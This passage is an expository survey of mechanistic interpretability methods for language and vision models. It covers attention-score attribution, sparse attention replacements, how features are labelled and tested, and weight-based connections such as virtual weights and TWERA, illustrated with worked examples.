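Tracing back from "Yes" led to a "plausible properties of things" feature, and from "No" to a "discordant statements" feature. Both received strong input from features on the "banana" token. Those features varied a little between the prompts, but not in a way that could explain the opposite answers, so a list of the source features would have been of little use.

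The difference was in the heads that carried the edges. Kamath and colleagues call one set concordance heads and the other discordance heads. Both compare the colour, on the query side, with "banana", on the key side:

| Pair of features | Concordance heads' score | Discordance heads' score |
|---|---|---|
| Yellow and banana | Higher | Lower |
| Red and banana | Lower | Higher |

To check this, the researchers took the yellow prompt, suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one on the query side of these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer changed to "No". Amplifying the output of a single head of either kind could also reverse an answer.

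Turning "No" into "Yes" took larger changes than turning "Yes" into "No". Kamath and colleagues suggest that several concordance heads may each check a different aspect of a statement, and that all of them must find a match. This would be like a person rejecting 24 × 4 = 1023331 without working out the product.

The same heads also distinguish "18+5=23" from "18+6=23". At "23", features for numbers separated by an interval of 5 are active. These features raise the concordance heads' score when paired with "5" and lower it when paired with "6". Again, the researchers saw no clear sign that the model had computed the sum beforehand.

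If they are right, this trace ends differently from the one for World War II. The verdict that the statement is true comes from fixed weights that give "yellow" and "banana" a high score together, and no earlier feature contains it. However, an explicit calculation could be hidden in the errors. Kamath and colleagues also don't yet know exactly which inputs the heads turn into a signal of correctness, or how many kinds of property the heads can check.

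### Competition and position

QK attribution explains a single score, but the head's behaviour depends on how that score compares with the others. Suppose "Sally" has a score of 4.0, as in the invented example, and the only other candidate has 1.0. Softmax then gives "Sally" 95% of the attention. If the text also contains a name with a score of 5.0, the share for "Sally" drops to 27%, although no term in its own score has changed.

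A researcher can look through the scores at the other positions for the reason a head attends where it does, but Kamath and colleagues have no automatic way to pick out the scores that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could follow a rule such as "attend to A if it is present, and otherwise to B" just by giving A a higher score. Studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal this rule.

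The other gap in the explanation is token position. Many models use rotary position embeddings, which alter the query and key calculations depending on where the tokens are. The attention score then depends on information that is not in the residual stream, and the same two features can contribute different amounts at different distances. In the Sally example, a "first name" feature matched a "title preceding name" feature. In a text with several titles, the name should go with the nearest one, and the two features alone don't explain how the head finds it.

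An attribution can also be correct on every example a researcher checks and still suggest the wrong general rule. Haiku receives years such as 1776 as two tokens, "1" and "776", and Luger and colleagues studied a head that attends from the second token to the first. The attributions pair a feature for "1" with a feature for the three digits, a pairing that would fit any year from 1000 to 1999. But when the researchers tried different years in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

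### Replacing the attention layers

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, published in 2026, still freezes attention patterns rather than explaining them. Other researchers have tried to do for attention what transcoders do for MLP layers.

*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that attention heads, like neurons, are poor units of analysis because one head may do several jobs and several heads may share a job. It proposes a replacement, Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa), which is trained to predict an attention layer's output using thousands of small heads. Each small head writes in a single direction, and only the most active ones contribute to the output at each token.

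| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | About 6,000 | About 32,000 |
| Active Lorsa heads per token | 64 | 128 |
| Separate sets of query and key weights | 96 | 256 |
| Parameters per layer, original | 2.25 million | 64 million |
| Parameters per layer, Lorsa | 18 million | 512 million |

The small heads can have quite specific functions. When Llama-3.1-8B reads "36+62=", three of them bring the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three.

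He and colleagues also used a language model to rate how easy Lorsa's heads for Pythia-160M are to interpret, compared with autoencoder features. In 24 comparisons across the layers, Lorsa's heads did better in 6 and worse in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15. They are about as easy to interpret as the features, at least by this automated measure.

Lorsa simplifies what a head carries much more than what determines where it attends. In these two models, 64 or 128 Lorsa heads share each set of query and key weights, which have as many dimensions as an original head's. Performance dropped when He and colleagues used fewer dimensions. Luger and colleagues raise the same concern, and add that Lorsa splits a behaviour such as copying, which can write many different tokens, among many heads when it may be better to treat it as one.

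The two groups also differ on how often a function is spread across several attention heads. He and colleagues report that about 25% of their Lorsa heads are spread over more than one original head. Luger and colleagues suspect that functions are spread this way but know of no confirmed case in a real language model. The groups disagree partly about what counts as a case. One Lorsa head that helps to repeat the word "you" is divided almost equally between two original heads, but each of those is recognisably an induction head. Luger and colleagues are looking for a behaviour that is hard to see in any single head and only emerges from several together.

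The 2026 version of the Lorsa paper reports an early attempt to replace every part of a toy transformer with sparse units, which revealed "clean global circuits". For real language models, the same group, OpenMOSS at Fudan University, combines Lorsa with transcoders in what it calls complete replacement models. It introduced these in February 2026, according to its software library, *Llamascopium*. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets anyone build circuit graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, an open model. In these graphs, each attention unit has its own node, shown with the features and pairs of features that made the unit attend where it did.

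A trace can therefore continue through attention without a separate analysis, but it depends on two substitutes instead of one. He and colleagues found that Lorsa tends to make errors on the same tokens as autoencoders trained on the same layer, so both methods may miss some of the computation. Their early attempts to find Lorsa heads that influence where later heads attend, the kind of link the Sally trace depends on, also failed.

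Some newer methods avoid substitutes. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) looks for the low-dimensional signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another, and extracts a circuit from a single run of the original model. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (Lee, Belinkov and colleagues, 2026) divides the space in which a head compares queries and keys into a few interpretable components.

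Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Attention Post-Training for Mechanistic Interpretability*, train models further so that there is less attention to explain. Models of up to 7 billion parameters kept their original pretraining loss with only about 0.4% of their attention connections, and their circuits for specific tasks had up to 100 times fewer edges. These circuits are much easier to read, but they come from the retrained model, and the original may have done the same tasks differently.

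## How features get their labels, and whether a label can end the chain

An attribution graph consists of numbers, so a researcher has to label its features. For the acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues calculated that a feature in layer 1 contributed 0.098 to a "say DA_" feature. A researcher can't tell from that number that the layer 1 feature responds to the word "Digital". Based on this prompt alone, the feature could equally respond to capitalised words, or to adjectives in the names of organisations.

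A feature's label comes from texts other than the one whose output is being explained. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers who trace circuits have labelled features by hand, mainly from the texts that activate a feature most and the tokens it promotes. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) instead labels the features of one graph by how they behave on further prompts. Either way, the explanation of a single output contains a global claim about each of its nodes, that the feature responds to the same property wherever it is active.

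A local explanation needs its labels to hold only for inputs close to the original, such as the acronym prompt with a different organisation in it. If the "Digital" feature also responds to something in Korean recipes, the label is false as a general claim, but it doesn't mislead a reader of this graph. However, the texts that activate a feature most may be nothing like the original prompt, so a label that fits those texts may not hold for similar prompts.

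Researchers often stop tracing at a feature because its label looks clear, well before they reach the input tokens. If the label is wrong, they have stopped at a feature they don't understand.

### Looking at what activates a feature

The most common way to label a feature is to run the model on a large collection of texts, pick out the ones that activate the feature most, and look for what they have in common. A person or a language model can do this.

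A label can depend on the dataset used to find it. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) describes neuron 221 in BERT, an early language model. In one dataset, the sentences that activated it most seemed to be about song titles. In a set of 58,645 Wikipedia sentences, the top sentences had nothing to do with song titles, and those from a collection of books suggested a third interpretation. Many other neurons behaved similarly. Each pattern was real in its own dataset, which is why the paper calls this an illusion and recommends using several datasets.

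Such illusions arise easily because the top examples show only a feature's strongest activity. Suppose a feature reaches 10 on texts about biology and 6 on computer code. In a dataset with plenty of biology, all of the top 20 examples will be about biology. If a researcher labels the feature "biology" based on those examples, the label won't apply when the feature is active at 5 on a piece of code.

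People are also good at finding patterns. Sharkey and colleagues note that this method often yields plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions, so a plausible label is weak evidence that the network uses the direction. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) set a stricter standard. Two raters accepted a label only if they saw a clear pattern in all 20 top examples and in random examples of weaker activity. The paper acknowledges that raters can still be overconfident about features with several meanings and miss features with abstract meanings.

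A label can also be much broader than the feature. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that was labelled "third-person singular verbs" but responds to the word "Hates" in film titles. The top examples fit both descriptions because "Hates" is a third-person singular verb, but texts written to match the broader label did not activate the feature.

### Testing a label

Writing new texts from a label is a demanding test of the label, because the texts don't come from the examples that suggested it. Neuronpedia's label for another feature in *SAEExplainer* was about instructions for web development, but texts written from that label didn't activate the feature at all. Both cases were chosen to show the paper's own method at its best, so they don't show how common such failures are.

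A test that takes less compute uses existing texts. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes Anthropic's version. One language model writes a label, and a model then uses it to predict how active the feature will be on other texts. The feature's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. In *Circuit Insights*, Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) say that such scores take little compute but miss many of the ways a label can fail.

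The strictest test of a label is to rebuild the part it describes. Sharkey and colleagues cite a vision network in which researchers replaced the components of a curve detector with simple handmade ones to check their account of what it did. Researchers have put few labels through anything like this. Sharkey and colleagues regard every label as a hypothesis until someone tests it, and say that researchers in the field have too often treated hypotheses as conclusions.

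### Labels from causes and effects

The top examples show what a text contains when a feature is active, but not which part of the text activated it. Attribution can identify that part by measuring how much each earlier token contributed.

A researcher who looks only at the token where a neuron is active can miss both the cause and the effect of that activity, because either may be at a distant token. Arora and colleagues took 128 neurons from each layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and traced their activity back to the input tokens. The eight preceding tokens explained a neuron's activity well only in the first three layers. More than half of the time, the first-layer neuron that contributed most to the next token was at an earlier position than the one where the model made that prediction.

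ADAG labels groups of neurons by which tokens activate them and which logits they change. On questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", Arora and colleagues compared its labels with human ones for eight groups, again by how well a language model could predict the scores from the label:

| | Human labels | ADAG's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Which tokens activate the group | 0.78 | 0.77 |
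| Which logits the group changes | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The comparison favours ADAG, because ADAG generates several candidate labels and keeps the highest-scoring one. The averages also hide some failures, such as the "say Austin" group, where ADAG's label for the activating tokens scored 0.44 and the human label scored 0.67.

Sharkey and colleagues point out that many attribution methods use gradients, which can approximate a large change badly. Some popular methods produced results that didn't depend on the model or on the process that generated its data.

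Researchers can also construct an input that activates a feature as strongly as possible by adjusting a starting input step by step, so they are not limited to the examples in a dataset. But according to criticisms that Sharkey and colleagues review, ordinary examples may help people more than synthesised ones. Current methods also struggle to find trojans, which are harmful behaviours planted in a network.

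The simplest way to label a feature by its effects is to multiply its decoder vector by the weights that produce the logits, and list the tokens it promotes. This gives labels like "say DAG". The method captures only the feature's direct effect, and most of an early feature's influence may pass through later features. To measure that influence, researchers change the feature and run the rest of the model. This can mislead too. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) demonstrates an illusion that can arise when researchers alter activations along directions they choose.

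The words that activate a feature and the feature's effect on the model's output can suggest quite different labels. Golimblevskaia and colleagues describe a feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B that activates on the word "on" and on certain verbs. Its main effect, which a label based only on those words would miss, is to make the model write phrases such as "the basis of" or "based on".

Automatic labelling can now be very simple. Ameisen and colleagues could not find a good automatic way to group features, but Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, gave the feature descriptions to a language model and asked it to group the features. For questions about capitals, the model produced a group for the intermediate step, such as Texas, on 97 of 100 prompts. However, researchers already knew which group to expect in this task, and any errors in the existing descriptions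 carry over to the groups.

### The circle of variables and operations

Labelling a feature by its causes or effects describes it in terms of other parts of the network, which need labels as well. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, explains the difficulty by comparing a network to a compiled computer program that has lost its variable names. The operation y = x + 5 is meaningless to someone who doesn't know what x and y represent, but what they represent depends on how the program uses them in operations like this one.

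We can resolve a circle like this if we know something outside it. For example, the equations y = x + 5 and x = y − 5 define each number in terms of the other, and infinitely many pairs satisfy both. But if we also learn that x is 7, then y must be 12.

People who reverse engineer programs have this kind of outside knowledge, because they can usually see what goes into a program and what comes out. Suppose a program contains two lines:

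c = a × b

d = c × 0.2

Here c could be the area of a floor or the length of a journey. If we find out that a is a price, that b is a quantity, and that the program prints d next to the word "Tax", then c is the cost before tax and 0.2 is the tax rate. We needed to know about both the inputs and the output to work this out. With only the inputs, d could have been a discount, and with only the output, we wouldn't know what was being taxed.

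Olah notes that we generally understand the inputs and outputs of a neural network. In transformers that have only attention layers, researchers can describe all the operations in terms of inputs and outputs, without using intermediate variables. MLP layers prevent this in most models, but the inputs and outputs still constrain the features between them, because a feature's activation and its effect on the logits are both definite functions of the tokens. So even if features are explained in terms of one another, their labels can in principle be grounded in the inputs and outputs.

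However, the inputs and outputs don't determine how to divide the network into variables. A program that needs a and b could store a + b and a − b instead, and recover a by adding the two and halving the result, without changing its inputs or outputs. Olah considers finding the right division essential, because a researcher can only make progress with pieces that make sense separately. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders are attempts to find such pieces. A good label doesn't help much if the piece it describes is badly chosen.

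It is also hard to use what we know about a network's inputs and outputs to understand the features in between. A language model may have dozens of layers between its input and output, compared with the single intermediate step in a tax calculation. Each feature is a definite function of the input tokens, but that function could be as hard to summarise as a hash function.

Unlike many programs, a single run of a transformer has no loops. A researcher can therefore label the first layer's features from the tokens, the second layer's from the tokens and the first layer's features, and so on. No label depends on a later one, so the process is recursive rather than circular, with the tokens as its base case.

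### WeightLens: labels that start at the embeddings

Golimblevskaia and colleagues' method, WeightLens, labels transcoder features in this way, with no dataset and no language model to write the descriptions. A label is a list of tokens that activate the feature. For each feature, starting in the earliest layer, WeightLens does three things:

1. It compares the feature's encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. Tokens whose match is far above average become candidates.
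2. It finds the earlier features with unusually strong fixed connections to this one, and adds the tokens from their labels to the candidates.
3. It runs the model on each candidate by itself, and keeps only those that activate the feature.

Inheriting labels from earlier features can work when comparing a feature directly with token embeddings fails. A feature in layer 20 of Gemma-2-2B is active on forms of the word "all". The tokens whose embeddings match it best are "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente", none of which activates it. But it has a very strong connection to a feature in layer 18, whose best matches are "All", "all" and "ALL", so it inherits the right tokens. The same connection appears in an attribution graph for "The team completed all", where the layer 18 feature contributed 8.03 to the layer 20 feature, nearly as much as the token "all" itself (8.91).

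Without the third step, mistakes would build up. As a rough illustration, if a label lost a fifth of its correct information each time a feature inherited it, only about a third would be left after five steps. Golimblevskaia and colleagues found many misleading connections that this step removes. For example, one feature in layer 21 responds mainly to insects that live on plants, especially larvae, yet one of its strongest connections is to a feature for lists of frequently asked questions.

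The check also limits the method to features that respond to single tokens. WeightLens found at least one token that passed the check for 58.8% of the features in GPT-2 Small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. The share fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in those of GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues think rotary position embeddings, which Gemma and Llama use, may be the reason. Layer 12 of Gemma was the hardest to label from its weights, and most of its features responded to very specific patterns in context.

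A test on Gemma compared WeightLens labels with those on Neuronpedia and those from another method based on top examples, using about 250 features per layer. Texts that a language model wrote from WeightLens labels generally activated the features more reliably. The other labels did better on purity, which measures whether a feature is active only on inputs that fit its label. WeightLens labels are therefore mostly accurate but incomplete.

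A label can pass the check and still be incomplete. WeightLens labels one feature in layer 3 "receptor", and many of the texts that activate it most do contain that word. But the feature is also active on Python code for drawing plots, which is the only thing Neuronpedia's label mentions. Words like "plots" and "plotted" were among the candidates because the feature has a strong connection to an earlier one for such words. The check removed them because they did not activate the feature on their own, without surrounding code.

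Features like this need a different method. Golimblevskaia and colleagues' second tool, CircuitLens, collects texts that activate a feature at every strength and keeps only the tokens that contributed to the activation through attention. It then groups the texts by which earlier parts of the network activated the feature, and a language model describes each group. One feature in layer 12 was active on texts that seemed to have nothing in common. The tokens CircuitLens kept showed that each text referred to something definite, for example by returning to something already mentioned or by using words like "this" or "the former".

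Unlike WeightLens, CircuitLens needs a dataset and a language model, so it doesn't provide a neat base case. But the features that WeightLens can't label are hard to label in general. Neuronpedia's labels for them also scored worse than its labels for token-based features.

### iERF: tracing image features to pixels

Kim, Han and Kwak (2026), in *From Local to Global to Mechanistic*, use a recursion of the same kind for networks that classify images. Their unit is the list of activations at one position in one layer. Each unit gets a map of the pixels that it depends on, which they call its instance-specific effective receptive field, or iERF. The map of a unit j is a weighted mixture of the maps of the earlier units that feed into it:

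map(j) = Σ μ(i → j) · map(i)

At the base, the map of a pixel is just that pixel. The weight is the share of the later unit that came from the earlier one:

μ(i → j) = (c_i · v_j) / |v_j|²

where v_j is the later unit's list of activations and c_i is what the earlier unit contributed to it.

For example, suppose v_j is (3, 4) and two earlier units contributed (3, 1) and (0, 3). Their shares are 13/25 = 0.52 and 12/25 = 0.48. If the first depends only on pixel A, and the second depends equally on A and B, then A gets 0.52 + 0.24 = 0.76 of the evidence and B gets 0.24. Applying the rule layer by layer gives a map for every unit in the network.

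Kim and colleagues tested their method on 752 images with two convolutional networks, which are vision networks where each unit receives input only from a small area of the previous layer. They compared it with 13 other methods on five measures for each network, making ten comparisons. Some version of their method came first in eight, but no single version did best throughout. The most detailed version, which assigns evidence to individual pixels, had the most stable maps when noise was added to the images. But it scored only 0.07 and 0.08 for fidelity to the two networks, while a coarser version with a 28 × 28 grid scored 0.21 and 0.14.

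In another test, the researchers tried to fool the explanations by altering 100 images slightly, so that the network's output stayed almost the same while each image's explanation map moved towards that of a different image. The maps from their own method changed less than those from the other detailed methods tested.

The recursion stops at the last layer before the classifier, and Kim and colleagues use a gradient-based method to connect that layer to the final answer. For vision transformers, they replace the recursion with AttnLRP, an existing way of passing credit backwards through attention. The vision transformer results therefore support the idea of labelling a feature by the pixels it depends on, but are not evidence for the recursive formula.

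The maps are still striking because attention moves information around the image, so a feature can be active in one place and depend on another. One autoencoder feature is most active at places with no obvious connection to each other, but its maps highlight three round objects in one image, two dogs and a person in another, and the digit 3 on a ball in a third. Kim and colleagues label this feature "Three". Another feature, "Despair", was most active on an irrelevant patch of background but depended on some spilled pills. To check the maps more systematically, Kim and colleagues started from a blank image and added patches in order of importance. In most layers, the feature became active again sooner when they followed the maps than when they started with the patches where it had been most active.

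A map only shows where the evidence is, though Kim and colleagues describe it as a direct semantic label. To arrive at "Three", someone had to look at several maps and notice what the highlighted areas had in common. This is the method of top examples, with more information about which part of each example matters. WeightLens doesn't need this step when it works, because a word like "all" already means something to the reader. A pixel doesn't mean anything by itself, so a trace can reach the input of a vision network and still leave the feature without a label.

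### When a label is enough

Whether a trace can stop at a label depends partly on what the label describes. The label "say DAG" describes a feature's effect, so a trace that stopped there wouldn't explain what activated the feature. A label like "the word 'Digital'" describes what activates its feature, and the reader can see that word in the prompt, so the trace can reasonably stop there for someone asking why the model wrote an acronym with a D in it.

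The label also has to be right for the prompt in question, and this is often easy to check. Suppose a trace of the Malkowski sentence stops at a feature labelled "Polish surname". A researcher can replace the name with Smith, with another Polish surname, and with après-ski. The feature should be active only for the Polish surname. These few runs don't prove that the label holds for every text, but they test it on the inputs a local explanation has to cover. Similar tests on a piece of plotting code would also reveal the problem with the "receptor" feature.

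Finally, the label has to make sense without constant reference to other features. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) calls this property independent additivity, meaning that the explanation of several active features together is the sum of their separate explanations. Without it, a researcher would have to study combinations of features, and 25,000 features form more than 300 million pairs.

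Autoencoders and transcoders meet this condition in one respect, because each active feature adds its own vector to the reconstruction, whatever else is active. But what the network does next can depend on which features occur together. In the banana example, "yellow" and "banana" are both clear labels, but the model answered "Yes" because some attention heads give that pair a high score, so an explanation that stopped at the labels would leave out the step that decided the answer.

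## Connections between features that hold for every input

A label like "yellow" is meant to fit a feature on every text, but the edges of an attribution graph describe a single prompt. Explaining what a model does over many inputs also requires connections that stay the same across inputs, and the weights are the obvious place to look for them. For one simple kind of transformer, the weights alone give an explanation that is both global and end-to-end.

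### Transformers without MLP layers

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied transformers that have attention layers but no MLP layers. If such a model has a single attention layer, its heads read the token embeddings and write directly to the logits. When a head attends to an earlier token a, it changes the logit of a possible next token b by

attention to a × (u_bᵀ O V e_a)

e_a is the embedding of a, O V is the fixed matrix the head applies to the information it moves, and u_b contains the weights that produce the logit of b. The part in brackets depends only on a and b, so a researcher can compute a table of its values for every pair of tokens. For example, if the entry for "Poland" and "Warsaw" is 3.0 and the head gives "Poland" 40% of its attention, the head raises the logit of "Warsaw" by 1.2, regardless of the rest of the text.

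A similar table gives the head's attention scores. Ignoring position, the score for two tokens also depends only on which tokens they are, because it is computed from their embeddings and the fixed query-key matrix. Another table gives the current token's direct effect on the logits. In models with several attention layers, heads can also use the outputs of earlier heads. This adds tables for combinations of heads, but their rows and columns are still tokens.

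This explanation needs no further tracing and holds for every input, but it is very long. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

The method fails for MLP layers because the effect of one input on a neuron depends on the neuron's other inputs. Suppose an earlier feature adds 1 to the input of a ReLU neuron. If the other inputs add up to −3, the neuron outputs 0 with or without the feature. If they add up to 2, the neuron outputs 3 with the feature and 2 without it. The feature can therefore change the neuron's output by 0 on one text and by 1 on another, so no single number describes the connection.

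Researchers can use a gradient to measure the connection between two features on one text, but Dunefsky and colleagues point out that the gradient changes with the input. Averaging the gradient over many texts gives a general figure, but the average doesn't show how much the connection mattered on a particular text.

### The fixed part of a contribution

Transcoders avoid this problem, since an earlier feature's contribution to a later one at the same token is its activation times a fixed connection, as in the Malkowski example. Dunefsky and colleagues showed in 2024 that the connection is a dot product of two vectors:

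contribution = a_s × (d_s · e_t)

Only the activation a_s depends on the input. The vectors are the source's decoder vector d_s and the target's encoder vector e_t. For example, the surname feature might have the decoder vector (0.4, −0.2, 0.1), and the "Polish family" feature the encoder vector (0.5, 0.1, 0.2). Their dot product is 0.20 − 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.2, which is the strength of the connection on every prompt:

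| Prompt | Activation of the surname feature | Connection | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A text about the Malkowski cousins | 4.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| A list of chess players with one Polish name | 1.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the "Polish family" feature has a threshold of 0.5, the surname feature is enough to activate it on the first prompt but not on the second.

Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) call the constancy of such connections edge invariance in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*. When a feature's main contributor is active again on a new input, they largely expect the feature to be active too, unless other features now inhibit it. The chess prompt is another exception, because the contributor is active there but too weak to activate the feature.

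A researcher can now answer some questions without finding a suitable text. To learn whether English surnames would also push the "Polish family" feature towards activity, it is enough to compute the dot product for the English surname feature. The same calculation works for tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of a feature in the first MLP layer of GPT-2 Small by the embedding of every token. The highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggested that the feature generally responds to Polish surnames. (WeightLens starts with the same comparison.)

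For a cross-layer transcoder, Ameisen and colleagues compute the virtual weight V_st between a source feature s and a target feature t. They add up the decoder vectors of s for the layers before t, then take the dot product of this sum with the encoder vector of t.

The virtual weight covers only influence that travels along the residual stream at one token position. An attention head can also carry the source feature's output to another token, and the amount of attention depends on the input even though the head's matrices are fixed. The source can also act on the target through other features, which have their own thresholds. A list of all virtual weights is therefore not a global explanation of the model, even if the transcoder is perfect.

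### Local and global circuits

Ge and colleagues use "local" and "global" to distinguish what a circuit explains, rather than how many inputs the explanation covers. A local circuit explains why an intermediate feature is active, and a global circuit, which they also call end-to-end, explains the logits.

One of their local circuits explains a feature in GPT-2 Small that is active inside square brackets. They used the text "0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4" and measured how much a feature for the opening bracket contributed at each number:

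| Position | Contribution, as a share of the feature's activation |
|---|---|
| The 1s | 104.1% |
| The 2 | 102.6% |
| The 3 | 314.2% |

The shares exceed 100% because other contributions are negative. The inner bracket closes before the 3, and a feature for the closing bracket suppresses the "inside brackets" feature. On average, 83.8% of the opening bracket's contribution passed through a single attention head. This head attends to brackets whatever the current token is, which suggests the mechanism would work on other texts with brackets.

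GPT-2 Small can complete the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". The circuit for this prompt runs from the tokens to the logits, so it is global in the sense of Ge and colleagues. It is still a local explanation, because it doesn't cover other inputs. The bracket circuit stops at an intermediate feature, but its connections may hold for many more inputs.

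### Connections that the model never uses

A researcher who wants a global picture could rank all the virtual weights into a feature and study the strongest. Ameisen and colleagues tried this in their 18-layer model for a feature that promotes the names of games. Many of the features most strongly connected to it were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

They attribute this to interference. Millions of features share the residual stream, so nearly every feature has some connection to every later one. Two features that are never active together can have a large virtual weight between them, but the connection does not affect the model's behaviour.

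Because there are so many features, strong connections can arise by chance. Suppose the virtual weights from a million earlier features to the "Polish family" feature are random and follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 0.05. About 32 of them would be greater than 0.2, the weight from the surname feature. A researcher who ranked the features by virtual weight would find these irrelevant features above the surname feature.

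Ameisen and colleagues describe two remedies. One is to study only features that are active in a narrow domain, and the other is to take into account how often two features are active together. For the second, they multiply the virtual weight by an average over many texts. The simpler version is the expected residual attribution, or ERA:

ERA = V_st × E[a_s · 1(a_t > 0)]

E stands for the average over all token positions in the texts, and 1(a_t > 0) is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. ERA is the average contribution of the source, counting only positions where the target is active. Since weak activity often has no clear meaning, Ameisen and colleagues prefer a version that gives more weight to positions where the target is strongly active. They call it the target-weighted expected residual attribution, or TWERA:

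TWERA = V_st × E[a_s · a_t] / E[a_t]

Here is an invented example with ten token positions. The "Polish family" feature is active at two of them, at 0.5 and 1.5.

| Earlier feature | Its activation at those two positions | Virtual weight | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python error message | 0 and 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Polish surname | 2 and 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.70 |
| Capitalised word | 10 and 10 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

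The feature for error messages has the largest virtual weight but is never active with the target, so both formulas remove it. When Ameisen and colleagues ranked their game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of the connections made sense. Another feature for game names and one for ultimate frisbee stayed near the top, while many unrelated features disappeared.

The last row of the table illustrates an objection that Ameisen and colleagues raise themselves. The connection from "capitalised word" is weak, but the feature is active so often that its TWERA comes close to that of the surname feature. They found many extremely small virtual weights with a high TWERA, so the formula not only removes interference but also changes which of the remaining connections look important.

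Both formulas also handle inhibition badly. When a familiar name turns off one of Haiku's "can't answer" features, for example, that position adds nothing to ERA or TWERA. A connection that always turned off its target would score zero on both, however important it was.

The averages also depend on the texts used to compute them, so a different collection could give a different ranking. Like virtual weights, both scores leave out everything that attention carries between tokens.

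### Adding two numbers

The other remedy, restricting the analysis to a narrow domain, worked well for addition. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=" with a and b from 0 to 99. They kept only the features that were active on at least 10 of these prompts and examined the virtual weights between those features.

In a domain this small, a researcher can plot a feature's activity for every possible input, with *a* on one axis and *b* on the other. A diagonal stripe means the feature responds to a certain sum, and a regular grid of dots means it responds to the last digits of both numbers. These plots describe the features completely within this domain, so researchers don't have to guess a label from a few of the inputs that activate a feature most strongly.

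The features that do the main work are of three types:

| Type | What it responds to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add | One of the two numbers | A number ends in 9 |
| Lookup table | A combination of the two numbers | One ends in 6 and the other in 9 |
| Sum | The result | The sum ends in 5 |

Add features connect to lookup-table features, which connect to sum features. There are also shortcuts, such as the lookup-table feature for 6 and 9 directly promoting answers that end in 5. Other features compute the approximate size of the sum in parallel, and almost none represent the full answer until the last few layers. This is a general version of the circuit that Ameisen and colleagues found for 36 + 59.

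They also explain why the lookup-table features are necessary. If a feature's inputs come only from add features, each depends on a alone or on b alone, so their total for a + b has the form g(a) + h(b). Now compare four sums:

[g(1) + h(4)] + [g(2) + h(3)] = [g(1) + h(3)] + [g(2) + h(4)]

A feature for "the sum is 5" would have to be active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so both brackets on the left would have to pass its threshold. At least one bracket on the right would then pass it too, so the feature would also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5. The model therefore needs an intermediate step. This argument covers all the prompts at once, which a trace of a single sum cannot do.

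Most of the connections on the addition prompts were interpretable, unlike those of the game feature. Restricting the analysis to addition prompts removes features from unrelated texts, which cause much of the interference. Some interference remains, because a feature for sums near 20 and a feature for sums near 180 both belong to the domain but are never active together. The plots probably help too, because a connection is easier to judge when the meaning of both features is exact.

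The explanation is global only over these prompts. The same features may be active on dates or prices, where other connections could matter. Ameisen and colleagues add that some of the less important features are hard to interpret and may be artefacts, and that the transcoder's features may not be the simplest way to divide up the calculation. Their interactive map of the virtual weights covers 2,931 features in the smaller 18-layer model, not in Haiku.

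### Splitting up the original weights

Virtual weights connect features of a transcoder. Parameter decomposition avoids this substitute by splitting up the weights of the original model.

In Filan's interview *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition*, Sharkey explains the aims of an early version of the method. It treats all the weights of a network as one long list of numbers and looks for components, which are lists of the same length. The components must add up to the original weights, the network should need as few of them as possible on any one input, and each component should be simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the method could return the whole network as its only component.

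Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) argue in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* that this version takes too much computation and is too sensitive to its settings for practical use. They replaced it with one that could handle slightly larger models. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied a further version to a full but small language model, a transformer with four layers and 67 million parameters.

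The method divides each weight matrix into subcomponents, each of which reads along one direction and writes along another. For example, a matrix that doubles the first of two numbers and triples the second is the sum of a subcomponent that doubles the first and one that triples the second. On the input (4, 0), the network needs only the first subcomponent. For the real model, the method could use up to 38,912 subcomponents and used 9,972. The model needed an average of 205 at each token position.

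To decide which subcomponents an input needs, Bushnaq and colleagues train a second network to predict which ones they can remove without changing the output. The output must stay the same when they remove any combination of the unneeded subcomponents, fully or partly, not just all of them together. During training, a search procedure looks for the combinations whose removal changes the output most.

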